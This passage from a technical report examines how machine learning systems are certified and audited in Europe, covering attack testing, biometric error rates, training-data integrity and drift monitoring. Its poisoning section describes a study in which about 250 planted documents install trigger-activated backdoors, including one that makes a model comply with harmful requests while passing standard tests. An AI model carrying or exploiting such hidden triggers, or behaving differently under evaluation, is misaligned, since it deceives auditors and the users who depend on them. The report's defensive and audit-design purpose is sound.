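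The most useful rule for machine learning would let ENISA write technical specifications where standards bodies have produced nothing suitable, and the Commission could refer to them in a scheme. ENISA could then define an attack test for AI without waiting for an international committee, but it would still need research to choose a sensible limit. If a specification described new attacks in enough detail to help criminals, ENISA would share it only with those who need it, such as laboratories and vendors seeking certification. The Commission could then not refer to it in the scheme, so it would not be binding. This restriction might well apply to detailed instructions for fooling certified models.

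The proposal keeps the current Act's three assurance levels, which suit trained models to different degrees. At the level "basic", a review of the technical documentation can be enough, so an AI provider could pass without anyone attacking its model. At "substantial", the evaluator must show that the product has no publicly known vulnerabilities and that its security controls work. At "high", the evaluator must also assess whether the product resists skilled attackers.

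It is unclear what "publicly known vulnerabilities" would mean for a neural network. Most models would pass if the phrase covers only flaws recorded for a particular product, since few people record adversarial examples that way, but hardly any would pass if it covers a weakness that researchers have found in nearly every network of the same kind. The proposal allows evaluators to substitute other activities with equivalent effect where the prescribed ones are not appropriate. A scheme for AI would have to specify these substitutes, for example an attack with a stated limit on the size of the changes to the input.

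The proposal is not yet law. Digital Watch's *EPRS reveals critical Cybersecurity Act impact assessment gaps* reports that the proposal went to the European Parliament's industry committee. The Parliament's research service found that the Commission had made a strong case for reform but left several gaps in its analysis. In June 2026 the Parliament was still preparing its first-reading position, according to the legislative tracker BILL's *Cybersecurity Act 2*.

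Public debate has centred on China. The Commission wanted the power to designate countries as cybersecurity risks, so that the EU could exclude their suppliers from critical infrastructure. Around the end of November 2026 the member states reportedly dropped that plan because they feared Chinese retaliation (Le Monde Informatique, *Cybersecurity Act*, 2026). *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security* (Kitson, 2026) adds that regulators will concentrate on individual companies instead. None of this affects the certification rules directly.

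### Fingerprint readers as a precedent

Common Criteria laboratories have for years evaluated one kind of learned component, used in fingerprint and face recognition systems. These systems turn an image into a set of numbers, score how similar they are to the numbers stored when the user enrolled, and accept the user if the score exceeds a threshold. In modern products, a trained network does most of this processing.

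Evaluators use error rates in place of the missing specification. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts, and the false non-match rate is the share of comparisons of a person with themselves that it wrongly rejects. Moving the threshold to lower one rate raises the other, and a system that rejected everybody would have a false match rate of zero, so a requirement needs a limit for both.

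ISO/IEC 19989, a three-part standard from 2020, fits these ideas into the Common Criteria. The first part adds functional components for biometrics and further instructions for evaluators. The second covers the testing of error rates. The third covers presentation attacks, in which someone shows the sensor a fake, such as a silicone finger, a printed photograph or a mask. Pascu found that AI in general lacked extended components and an accompanying evaluation standard similar to these.

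The standard describes how to test, while other documents set the limits on error rates. One of these is a protection profile module for biometric enrolment and verification, written by an international community of vendors, laboratories and authorities. It covers unlocking devices such as phones, and developers use it together with a general protection profile for the device. The security target for a particular phone then states the highest error rates allowed and how confident the evaluator must be that the phone meets them.

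The US government's digital identity guidelines include such limits. The 2017 edition allowed a false match rate of at most 1 in 1,000, and the 2025 edition tightened this to 1 in 10,000. The 2017 edition also recommended that a system defeat at least 90 per cent of attempts with each type of fake.

### Thirty thousand comparisons

Suppose a security target promises a false match rate of at most 1 in 10,000, and the evaluator wants 95 per cent confidence. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false match in n independent comparisons is

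(1 − p)ⁿ.

The evaluator wants this chance to be at most 5 per cent for any reader that breaks the promise. Solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p.

For p = 1/10,000, the laboratory needs about 30,000 comparisons without a false match. This follows from the rule of three, under which n comparisons without an error support a claim that the error rate is at most 3/n. With one false match, the laboratory needs about 47,400 comparisons, and with two, about 63,000.

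A reader can perform better than promised and still fail the test. One with a true error rate of 1 in 20,000, half the promised rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 30,000 comparisons without an error. Even one with a rate of 1 in 100,000 fails about a quarter of the time. To pass reliably, a developer has to build a reader far better than the limit or pay for a larger test that tolerates a few errors.

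The other difficulty is finding enough people. If every comparison used two new people, the laboratory would need 60,000 volunteers. It can instead compare everyone with everyone else, so that 246 volunteers give 30,135 pairs. But these pairs are not independent. A volunteer whose fingerprint the reader easily confuses with others appears in 245 of them and could cause many errors, while a group without such a person might cause none. The evaluator has to allow for this, because the simple rule overstates how much confidence the test supports.

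The rate also describes a single attempt by someone who makes no effort to deceive. If a phone allows five attempts before it asks for a password, a thief who tries five fingers has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of unlocking it.

Fakes need a separate test. If a laboratory tries 100 silicone fingers and the reader rejects them all, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 per cent on the acceptance rate for fingers made with that recipe and that laboratory's skill. The limit does not apply to better recipes, so evaluators still need a vulnerability analysis in which they try to improve on the known ones.

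### Where the precedent stops

Biometric evaluators could replace the missing specification with a statistical claim because the task is narrow. Each comparison has one right answer, which the laboratory knows because it knows whose finger was on the sensor. Users resemble the test volunteers closely enough for the measured error rate to apply to them. The usual attacks also require someone to make a physical fake and hold it to a sensor, perhaps in front of a guard, and the device can lock after a few failures. Even in biometrics, limits on error rates do not rule out adversarial examples.

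The osteoporosis tool meets some of these conditions. It answers one question, and a bone density scan can check the answer independently of the X-ray. A protection profile could require the tool to miss no more than 5 per cent of patients with osteoporosis. If the tool were tested on 60 such patients and missed none, the rule of three would give 95 per cent confidence that it met this limit. If it missed 5 patients out of 200, the measured rate would be 2.5 per cent, but the tool would fail because the upper confidence limit would be slightly above 5 per cent.

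The result would hold for patients and X-ray machines like those in the test, but a clinic with older patients or a different machine would have reason to doubt it. A fingerprint reader, by contrast, comes with its own sensor. There is also no accepted set of manipulated X-rays equivalent to the silicone fingers. Agreeing on one would probably take time, judging from biometrics, where the BSI certified a protection profile for detecting fake fingerprints in 2010, ten years before ISO/IEC 19989 appeared.

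A large language model that advises insurance customers meets hardly any of the conditions. Many different answers to a question about a policy can be correct, so someone has to judge each one, and the judge makes mistakes. An evaluator could collect 30,000 questions from real customers, find no harmful answer, and conclude that the rate of harmful answers to such questions is at most 1 in 10,000. At a million questions a day, that rate would still permit 100 harmful answers.

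The figure would mean even less against someone who wants the model to reveal another customer's data. Such an attacker can use a computer to try variations of a question at almost no cost until one works, then reuse it and publish it for others. The failure rate for that question may be close to 100 per cent, even while the average over customers' questions stays below 1 in 10,000.

An evaluator can establish more about such a product by testing the parts around the model. Access rights determine whether the model can read other customers' files, and a developer can specify these rights completely and a laboratory can test them in the ordinary way. If the software gives the model only the logged-in customer's files, no question, however worded, will extract another customer's files from them. A security target for an AI product could make that claim under the current Common Criteria and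 leave the quality of the model's answers outside the certificate.

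## Checking the integrity of training data, 2025 and 2026

Access rights can prevent a language model from accessing other customers' files, but they do not change what it learned in training. An evaluator who suspects that training introduced a backdoor has to ask where the training data came from and who could have changed them. In 2025 and 2026, public bodies published catalogues of metrics for training data, and researchers found that a few hundred planted documents can compromise a language model.

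### Untampered data and suitable data

Criteria for training data often do not distinguish integrity from quality. Integrity means that nobody has tampered with the data, while quality means that the data suit the task, for instance because they are correct, complete and typical of the inputs the model will receive in use.

Suppose the hypothetical company that sorts photographs of damaged cars buys 100,000 labelled photographs from a repair chain and receives them exactly as the chain sent them. Their integrity is intact, but if the chain takes photographs only in daylight, the network will do badly on photographs taken at night. Now suppose the photographs cover all conditions and honest labellers got 1 per cent of the labels wrong. The 200 scratched doors that the bribed labeller marked as total losses raise the share of wrong labels to only 1.2 per cent, so a buyer who tolerates 2 per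 cent would accept the collection.

The EU's AI Act covers data quality and data poisoning in separate articles. Article 10, as quoted in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025), requires data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. Article 15 covers data poisoning as part of its cybersecurity requirement. The BSI's AIC4 likewise puts data quality and data management in separate areas. A draft European standard, prEN 18284, concentrates on quality. According to DIN's *Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, it defines metrics for characteristics such as representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, and the collection with 200 false total losses could score well on all four.

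### What each control can detect

A company that wants to protect the integrity of its training data usually starts by recording where each item came from, who labelled it and what happened to it afterwards, so that it can trace the damage if a supplier turns out to be dishonest. But these records can be false, and a correctly recorded source can still supply false data. One metric in ETSI's *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026), a technical report from the European standards body, is the share of critical data elements with a fully documented history. A score of 95 per cent means that 95 out of 100 elements have complete records, whether or not those records are accurate.

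Restricting access to training data keeps out strangers, but it does not stop a labeller who has been bribed, and it protects only data on computers that the company controls. Some public image collections, for example, are lists of web addresses from which each developer downloads the pictures. If the owner of a domain lets its registration lapse, an attacker can register the domain and put a different picture at the same address.

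A cryptographic hash would expose the swap. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number. Changing one pixel produces a completely different number, and the function is designed so that nobody can construct a second file with the same number. If the list includes a hash for every picture, the developer can hash each download and reject any that doesn't match its listed hash.

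For a large collection, the company can combine the hashes in a tree. It hashes each photograph together with its label, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains. Any change to a photograph or label changes this final hash. With 100,000 photographs, an auditor who holds the final hash needs at most 17 other hashes to check a single photograph, and doesn't need the rest of the collection.

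A matching hash proves only that the data have not changed since the hash was computed. If the company computes its hashes on 1 March and the labeller falsifies labels on 12 March, the hashes no longer match, and comparing them one by one shows which photographs to examine. Labels falsified on 12 February would go undetected, because the hashes were computed from the already falsified data. An attacker who can replace both the data and the stored hashes also goes undetected, so somebody outside the company should keep a copy of the last number.

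A digital signature adds evidence of who approved the data. The supplier signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature doesn't show that the data were sound, or that the key wasn't stolen. Neither a hash nor a signature ties the data to a model, since a company could show the auditor a clean, signed collection and train the model on different data. Berghoff and colleagues proposed a signed training log in 2020 to provide that link.

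People have to inspect labels to find those that were false from the beginning. If 5,000 photographs carry the label "total loss" and 200 of those labels are false, a random sample from the whole collection would probably include too few of the 200 to arouse suspicion. The company can do better by sampling the labels that a fraudster would profit from falsifying. A sample of 500 from the "total loss" group would contain about 20 photographs of scratched doors, which are hard to attribute to carelessness. However, the company has to guess what the attacker wants. Reviewers also miss clean-label attacks, in which the attacker leaves the label correct but alters the picture slightly, so that the network learns to associate a hidden pattern with that label.

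Statistical searches look for records that stand out, such as text full of improbable words or photographs that cause unusual activity inside a trained network. They can find poison that a reviewer would overlook, but they also flag unusual honest records. If a search flags 99 per cent of poisoned photographs and 1 per cent of clean ones, then among 100,000 photographs, 200 of them poisoned, it flags 198 poisoned and 998 clean ones, so about five in six alarms are false. The company can delete everything flagged and lose only about 1 per cent of its data. The search is less useful as evidence for an auditor, because an attacker who knows the method can make poisoned records look ordinary.

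### QUAIDAL, from principle to metric

In early July 2025 the BSI published QUAIDAL (Qualitycriteria for AI Trainingdata in AI Lifecycle), a draft catalogue for training data. According to Silicon Saxony's *BSI* (2025), a reprint of the agency's announcement, the catalogue is mainly for providers of high-risk systems, who have to turn the AI Act's abstract requirements into steps a development team can take. The BSI invited outsiders to contribute to the draft and also published it in machine-readable form.

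The catalogue has four levels. The top level contains ten quality criteria, such as representativeness and diversity. The next two contain building blocks and measures, and the lowest contains 143 metrics and methods, as heise online's *Data quality* reports. The BSI also wants training data to resist manipulation, because attackers can exploit weaknesses in the data.

Representativeness is an example of how the levels fit together. The principle is that the data should realistically reflect the population the system will deal with. For this, the BSI advises developers to record as many relevant characteristics as possible, cover rare combinations and weight subgroups deliberately.

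The car company might apply this advice using a simple, illustrative metric. It decides that time of day is a relevant characteristic and finds that 4,000 of its 100,000 training photographs, or 4 per cent, show cars at night, compared with 16 per cent of the photographs that insurers send. The metric is the first share divided by the second, which gives 0.25, where 1 would be ideal. The company can collect more night photographs, or it can give each existing one about 4.6 times the weight of other photographs in training, which brings their weighted share up to 16 per cent.

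This weighting improves quality but can increase the effect of tampering. If an attacker has poisoned some of the night photographs, each of those also counts 4.6 times. A company that weights rare groups should therefore check the origin and labels of examples from those groups more carefully than the rest.

The BSI designed the catalogue so that project managers can choose the measures that suit them. This makes it useful for development, but an auditor given a list of good results should ask which of the 143 metrics and methods the company left out, and why.

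### ETSI's metrics and the census trial

In its May 2026 report, ETSI defined 18 metrics with formulas. Help Net Security's *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* sorts them into four groups, covering the basic soundness of the data, their usability, fairness and privacy. One of the 18 is integrity, which ETSI defines to include freedom from unauthorised changes. Its formula, however, measures something else:

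integrity score = (completeness + accuracy + consistency) / 3.

In this formula, completeness is the share of expected values that are present, accuracy is the share of values with a permitted form and range, and consistency is the share of records that break no rule, such as a ban on duplicates. In ETSI's example of ten customer records, the three scores are 0.94, 0.89 and 0.90, which gives an integrity score of 91 per cent. The formula does not compare the data with an earlier version. The car company's collection could score 100 per cent even after the labeller's fraud, because "total loss" is a permitted label and no value is missing.

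ETSI tried the metrics on two public datasets. One contains simulated sensor readings from aircraft engines, and its integrity score was 100 per cent. The other has 32,561 training records from the 1994 US census, for models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. ETSI applied eight metrics to the census data, not including integrity.

| Metric | Result | What ETSI checked |
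|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 99.1% | 4,262 of 455,854 values were missing |
| Uniqueness | 99.93% | 24 pairs of records were identical |
| Consistency | 100% | Two rules, one of them that nobody who has never married is a husband or wife |
| Label quality | 100% | Income labels of 153 people with capital gains above $50,000 |
| Coverage | 100% | All five racial categories appeared |
| Representation bias | 0.36 | Share of high earners among women (10.9%) divided by the share among men (30.6%) |
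| Anonymity | 100% risk | The smallest group with the same age, race, sex and country had one member |
| Confidentiality | 0% | Sensitive fields were in plain text |

The privacy results are a useful warning to anyone who handles such records. The label quality score is much less informative, because it is based on 153 labels, less than half a per cent of the total, and on people whose income was obvious from another column. ETSI acknowledges that measuring the accuracy of demographic data usually requires an outside source, such as tax records, and that public datasets rarely come with one.

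The bias score is 0.36, far below the 0.8 threshold under which ETSI says people often see evidence of bias. The data may still accurately reflect what men and women earned in 1994. Someone could raise the score to 0.8 by falsely relabelling about 1,460 of the 10,771 women as high earners. The other seven results would hardly change, so the falsified dataset would look better than the genuine one.

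The working group behind the report also built an open-source tool that, according to Help Net Security, scores any dataset against all 18 metrics. The tool can't supply the outside knowledge that many of the metrics need. *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* (2026) sorts the metrics in two families of ISO standards into those that developers can compute from the data alone and those that require an expert's judgement or a clean reference dataset. A search for tampering also needs outside knowledge, because if the company bases its idea of a normal total loss on photographs that the labeller has already falsified, the false ones will look normal.

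ETSI recommends turning its definitions into a formal specification with standard test methods. For integrity, the specification would need a different formula, such as the share of records whose hash matches a value that an independent party recorded on a stated date.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

Researchers used to describe poisoning as a share of the training data. In one earlier experiment on language models, the attacker controlled 0.1 per cent of the text. If attacks need a fixed share, large models are safer, because 0.1 per cent of their very large training sets is more than most attackers could plant.

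Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Most of them worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic or Britain's Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest models trained on about 260 billion tokens. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and twice the standard amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and trained every combination three times.

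Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to make a model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues had the models continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the results, which is low for predictable text and high for random text. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

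The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for a 13-billion-parameter one. The larger model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text but was still vulnerable, possibly because larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution.

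The pattern held in two further experiments. In the first, the researchers continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned samples from 0.1 to 5 per cent, but success depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples the model had seen. In the second, they fine-tuned finished models (trained them further on a small set of examples) to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely reduced the success rate. Without the trigger, the models still refused such requests and did about as well as before on standard tests, so an evaluator who ran only those tests would not notice the attack.

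Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the safety training that developers add later, and earlier findings on this are inconclusive. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The behaviours tested were simple, and documents that end in random tokens should be fairly easy to filter out. Developers' largest models have far more than 13 billion parameters, so applying the result to them is an extrapolation. The experiments covered only language models, so they don't show how many photographs an attacker would need in the car company's case.

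### Why a limit in per cent fails

Suppose a criterion allows at most 0.1 per cent of a language model's training tokens to come from bad documents. The table applies this limit to the four model sizes, assuming 20 training tokens per parameter and the study's average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | Poisoned documents that a 0.1% limit allows |
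|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

The limit is too loose for every model, and it gets looser as models grow. Tightening it to 0.0035 per cent would be just enough to catch 250 documents in the smallest collection, but would still allow about 5,400 in the largest.

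A percentage limit suits honest mistakes because they are mostly scattered and don't train the model toward any particular behavior, but an attacker's records all train it toward the same one. A criterion should therefore set a percentage limit for ordinary errors and treat deliberate tampering separately, requiring the developer to search for other tampered records from the same source after even one confirmed case.

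An absolute limit, such as "fewer than 250 poisoned documents", would fit the evidence better, but that number comes from one attack, and another may need fewer. Souly and colleagues cite an experiment in which 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to make a language model treat arbitrary phrases as negative.

An auditor would also struggle to verify such a limit. If documents average 1,000 tokens, a collection of 260 billion tokens holds about 260 million documents, and 250 poisoned ones are roughly one in a million. By the rule of three, the auditor would have to read about 3.1 million randomly chosen documents without finding a poisoned one to be 95 per cent confident that there are fewer than 250. At a minute each, that would take about 52,000 hours, and the reader would have to recognise poisoned documents on sight. A sample of 3,000 is enough to verify the 0.1 per cent limit,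 counted in documents, but that limit offers almost no protection.

### Web text that no auditor can read in full

Developers of large language models take much of their text from the public web, where an attacker can plant text without access to the developer's computers. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of the tokens in Wikipedia. This would poison about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, a widely used training collection. That share is about 1,700 times what was enough to poison the 13-billion-parameter model. The estimate is an upper limit, but an attacker who manipulated far less text could still plant 250 documents.

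The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) offers 242 metrics for judging these summaries, including separate ones for whether the provider gives its name and its contact details. The metrics make it harder to publish an empty summary, but even a flawless summary describes sources in general terms and could not reveal a few hundred planted pages. A company that rents a model knows little more about the training data than the public does and depends on its supplier. The supply-chain provisions of the European standard EN 304 223 address this relationship.

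An auditor with access to the developer can still check a good deal without reading all the data. The developer can save the exact text it downloaded and record its hash, so investigators can search the right version if somebody later discovers a trigger. It can also limit how many documents any one website or account contributes without review, though an attacker with many accounts can get around this. Fine-tuning datasets, often written by outside contractors, are much smaller, so a reviewer may be able to read every example.

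The auditor can also test the filters by planting poison. Suppose the auditor writes 50 harmless documents with made-up triggers and adds them to a copy of the incoming text without telling the people who run the filters. If the filters remove 45, they catch about 90 per cent of such documents, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 78 to 97 per cent. At that rate, an attacker would have to plant about 2,500 documents to get 250 through. The result applies only to poison that resembles the auditor's. Souly and colleagues mention a method that teaches a model how to respond to a secret prompt even though neither the prompt nor the response appears in the training text.

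## Performance that changes after the audit

An audit covers one model at one time, even if it finds clean training data and good test results. Its findings can go out of date if the world changes while the model stays the same, which is called drift, or if the provider retrains the model. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) warns that a system that keeps training may be more or less accurate during the audit than when somebody relies on its results. Some assessment catalogues do not cover operation. *Towards the Assessment of Trustworthy AI* (Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues, 2025) proposes 21 controls, all for data collection, training and evaluation, although it defines reliability as performing as intended throughout a system's operational life.

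### New inputs and new right answers

*Trustworthy AI Operations*, a 2026 Fraunhofer IAIS white paper by Fink, Helmer and colleagues, distinguishes data drift, a change in the inputs, from concept drift, a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. Data drift changes P(x), the probability that input x occurs, while concept drift changes P(y | x), the probability that y is the right answer for input x.

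The hypothetical company that sorts photographs of damaged cars could face both kinds of drift. If an insurer starts to cover delivery vans, the company receives more photographs of vans. The right answer for each photograph doesn't change, so this data drift does no harm if the network already handles vans well. Concept drift occurs when spare parts become more expensive. A car is a total loss if repairing it would cost more than the car is worth, so an old hatchback with a dented door may be repairable in February but a total loss in March. The photographs look the same and the network gives the same answers, but more of those answers are wrong.

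The company can detect the vans on the day their photographs arrive. To detect the effect of higher prices, it has to compare the network's answers with repair invoices, which show what happened to the cars. Suppose the network handles 3,000 photographs a month, invoices take three months, and the higher prices double its error rate from 6 to 12 per cent on 1 March. By the end of May, the network has made about 1,080 errors instead of 540, and the company is only just receiving the first invoices for photographs handled since the change.

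The early invoices can also be misleading because they come mostly from easy cases. A workshop repairs a scratch in a week but may need two months to rebuild a front end. When an insurer pays for a total loss at once, the car is scrapped and nobody learns whether a workshop could have repaired it. To find out, the insurer would have to send appraisers to a random sample of apparently clear cases, which would delay the payments that the service was meant to speed up. For the osteoporosis tool in ENISA's medical case, the wait for outcomes could last years if a clinic learns of a missed diagnosis only when the patient breaks a bone.

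### Measuring a shift in the inputs

Because outcomes come late, monitoring often starts with the inputs. Fink and colleagues recommend two standard statistical tests that do not need correct answers. For a numerical feature such as brightness, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 16 per cent of photographs were darker than a certain level at the audit and 30 per cent are now, the gap is at least 14 percentage points. For categories such as vehicle type, the chi-square test squares the difference between the observed and expected counts in each category, divides the square by the expected count and adds up the results.

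Fink and colleagues present such tests as a way to also detect concept drift without knowing the correct answers. This works only if the inputs change when the correct answers do. A rise in the price of spare parts would not change brightness or vehicle type, so neither test would detect it.

Another common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which banks use to monitor credit scoring models. If p is a category's old share and q its new one,

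PSI = Σ (p − q) · ln(p / q),

where the sum runs over all categories. A category with an unchanged share adds nothing, and any other adds a positive amount, because p − q and the logarithm always have the same sign. By a widespread rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 needs no action and one above 0.25 indicates a large shift.

Suppose that small cars made up 50 per cent of the photographs at the time of the audit, family cars 30 per cent and vans 20 per cent. Six months later the shares are 40, 30 and 30 per cent. Then

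PSI = 0.1 · ln(0.5 / 0.4) + 0 + (−0.1) · ln(0.2 / 0.3) ≈ 0.022 + 0.041 ≈ 0.06,

which is too low for an alarm. At the audit, the network was right on 97 per cent of small cars, 95 per cent of family cars and 90 per cent of vans, or 95 per cent overall. With the new shares and the same accuracy in each category, the overall figure would be 94.3 per cent, still above the company's target of 94. But if many of the additional vans are a new electric model that the network has never seen, its accuracy on vans might fall to 80 per cent. Overall accuracy would then be 91.3 per cent, well below the target, while the PSI would still be 0.06, because the formula contains only shares. If vans continued to displace small cars, they would have to reach nearly a third of all photographs to set off the alarm.

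The chi-square test would have detected this shift. For 1,000 new photographs with these shares, its value is 70, and anything above about 6 is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. However, the test only shows whether a shift is larger than chance would explain. With 100,000 photographs, the value is also 70 when a single percentage point moves from small cars to vans, so a busy service would get alarms for trivial shifts. With 50 photographs, the test would miss the original shift.

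The company's choices can also hide drift. If it counts all vans together, a complete switch from diesel to electric vans leaves the PSI at zero. If it compares each month only with the one before, it can miss gradual change. When vans gain five percentage points a month at the expense of small cars, every monthly PSI stays below 0.02, but after four months the PSI measured against the audited data is 0.24. A criterion should therefore name the audited data as the reference and require accuracy figures for each category once outcomes are available.

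Like precision and recall, drift measures barely change when a few photographs are manipulated. DIN's *Goals, Methods and Metrics for Automated/Semi-Automated Runtime Monitoring of AI Systems* (2025), a German specification, covers only "non-adversarial" losses of performance, as its full title states.

### A new model under the old name

The usual remedy for drift is to retrain the model on recent data, which produces a model that nobody has audited. Suppose the car company's old network classifies 951 of 1,000 test photographs correctly and the retrained one 955. The new network might have corrected 32 of the old errors and made 28 new ones. It is better on average but worse for an insurer whose claims resemble those 28 photographs. Its robust accuracy may also have changed, and the company will not know until somebody repeats the attacks.

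Some checks take little effort. Developers who follow AI Verify, a testing framework from Singapore, record the statistical distribution of inputs and results so that they notice if these diverge during retraining, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Annex Crosswalk Combined with Description from AI Verify Process Checklist 1.24* (2024). They also look for anomalies across training runs. If the car company's old network classifies 5 per cent of the test photographs as total losses and the new one 8 per cent, the company should find out why before releasing the new one. The new network may be correcting an old bias, or somebody may have tampered with the corrections used for retraining.

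### What triggers a new assessment

The BSI developed AIC4 for services that keep improving their performance with training data, so the catalogue treats retraining as normal. The provider decides from its own monitoring when a model needs retraining, and does not need an auditor to approve the new model.

A Type 2 report helps because it covers a period in which the provider may have replaced the model several times. If the car company released new networks in February, April and June, the auditor can check whether each one passed the required tests before release. Good results are some reason to trust the network released in July, which the auditor never saw. But the auditor's opinion covers only that period. An insurer that reads a January-to-June report in December has six-month-old evidence about the release process. Under AIC4, the provider decides when to order a new audit, which in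 practice may depend on customers following the BSI's advice to request reports regularly.

Common Criteria schemes, including EUCC, certify a particular version of a product. When a developer changes a certified product, the developer analyses the effects of the change, and the certification body decides whether to extend the certificate or require another evaluation. A developer of ordinary software can show that a new error message does not affect the password check, but a developer who retrains a network has no comparable argument, because retraining can change every parameter. This helps to explain why ENISA's feasibility study left the problem of retrained and continuously learning models unresolved. EUCC also has a procedure for reassessing an unchanged product when the threats to it have changed. A scheme for machine learning could extend that procedure to drift, but it would also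 need to specify who must request the reassessment, because a developer with a valid certificate has little reason to request one.

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count. For example, the clinic that sells the osteoporosis tool could document that it will retrain the tool every quarter, use only X-rays from the same types of machine, and release a new version only if it misses at most 5 per cent of patients in a specified test. Retraining within those limits would not require a new assessment.

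Such a plan is the most practical way these rules handle retraining, because an assessor can examine the limits and the release test once and apply the result to many later versions. A vague plan would undo this benefit. If the clinic wrote only that it would "update the model to improve performance", almost any retraining would fit. So it matters who reviews the plan. Providers of many high-risk systems assess the systems themselves, so they approve their own plans and later judge whether a change falls within them. If an outside body has certified the system, the provider must tell that body about changes that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether they require a new assessment.

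Drift alone is not a modification, because nobody has changed the system. The Act deals with drift through monitoring after release. BSI Group (2026), a British standards company unrelated to the German agency, places drift detection under the monitoring plan that Article 72 requires. A guideline on the website of Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has separate chapters on continuous monitoring, periodic monitoring and incident reports. A provider that finds its system no longer complies must correct it or take it off the market. But the provider usually sees the evidence first, and it decides how closely to monitor the system.

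*A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes Malta's certification scheme, in which an initial audit checks whether an AI system functions correctly and later audits include live data. A follow-up audit is compulsory after every material change and at renewal every two years. The renewal audits give an auditor a chance to discover drift that the developer has overlooked, though possibly two years late. If every monthly retraining counted as a material change, the developer would need about two dozen audits between renewals.

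The table applies the German and EU rules to the osteoporosis tool, assuming that the clinic offers it as a cloud service and that each set of rules covers it.

| Event | AIC4 | EUCC | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors adopt a stricter definition of osteoporosis | The clinic should notice and respond | The certificate stays valid unless somebody requests a review | The clinic must monitor the tool and correct it if it no longer complies |
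| The clinic retrains the model as planned | The clinic tests and releases it | The certification body decides whether to evaluate it again | No new assessment if the model stays within the documented plan |
| The clinic retrains the model to predict fractures instead | The clinic changes its description, and the next audit covers the new purpose | New evaluation | New assessment |

The change to the stricter definition could make the tool wrong for thousands of patients, yet it is the event least likely to lead to an outside assessment.

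### Monitoring between audits

Several proposals would have evidence collected steadily between audits. Fink and colleagues build on MLOps (machine learning operations), a set of routines for developing, releasing and monitoring models. The company chooses metrics and thresholds in advance, and crossing a threshold triggers an alert, a retraining run or a search for more data. Developers also record each decision in ten fields, including who made it, by what method and why. If the car company recorded why it set its PSI alarm at 0.1, an auditor could question that choice a year later.

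BITMARCK, an IT company whose customers include most of Germany's statutory health insurers, has tried this approach. It divides each AI project into phases, from first idea to production, and a team has to satisfy a checklist before moving to the next phase. One data scientist said the decision records took an enormous amount of work in the first phase but were easier in the second. The company warns that teams who fill them in late may use them only to justify what they have already done. BITMARCK's experience is mostly with documentation during development, so it is weak evidence that the approach catches drift in operation.

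*AuditMAI* (2024) proposes an infrastructure for continuous auditing and collects questions that auditors might ask about a running system. For a system that extracts information from legal permits, one question is how the model's average confidence changes over time for each type of information. This is easy to measure because it does not require correct answers, but it has the same weakness as the other early signals, because the car company's network would be just as confident after spare parts became more expensive.

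The most formal proposal comes from Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*. They argue that occasional document-based audits cannot keep up with AI agents, which may exist for only seconds, and they want to copy the continuous monitoring that security departments already use for IT systems. They reviewed 13 AI auditing frameworks and found none that supported continuous assurance from start to finish. Their own framework did, but they judged it on a scale they had designed, which they acknowledge could bias the result.

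The method starts with a claim that a company's management is willing to defend and divides it into objectives, risks and tests. Each test produces a series of successes and failures, and its score is the share of successes. The scores of risks and objectives are weighted averages of the scores below them. The company compares each score with a threshold, and the score for the whole claim is shown as a green, amber or red signal.

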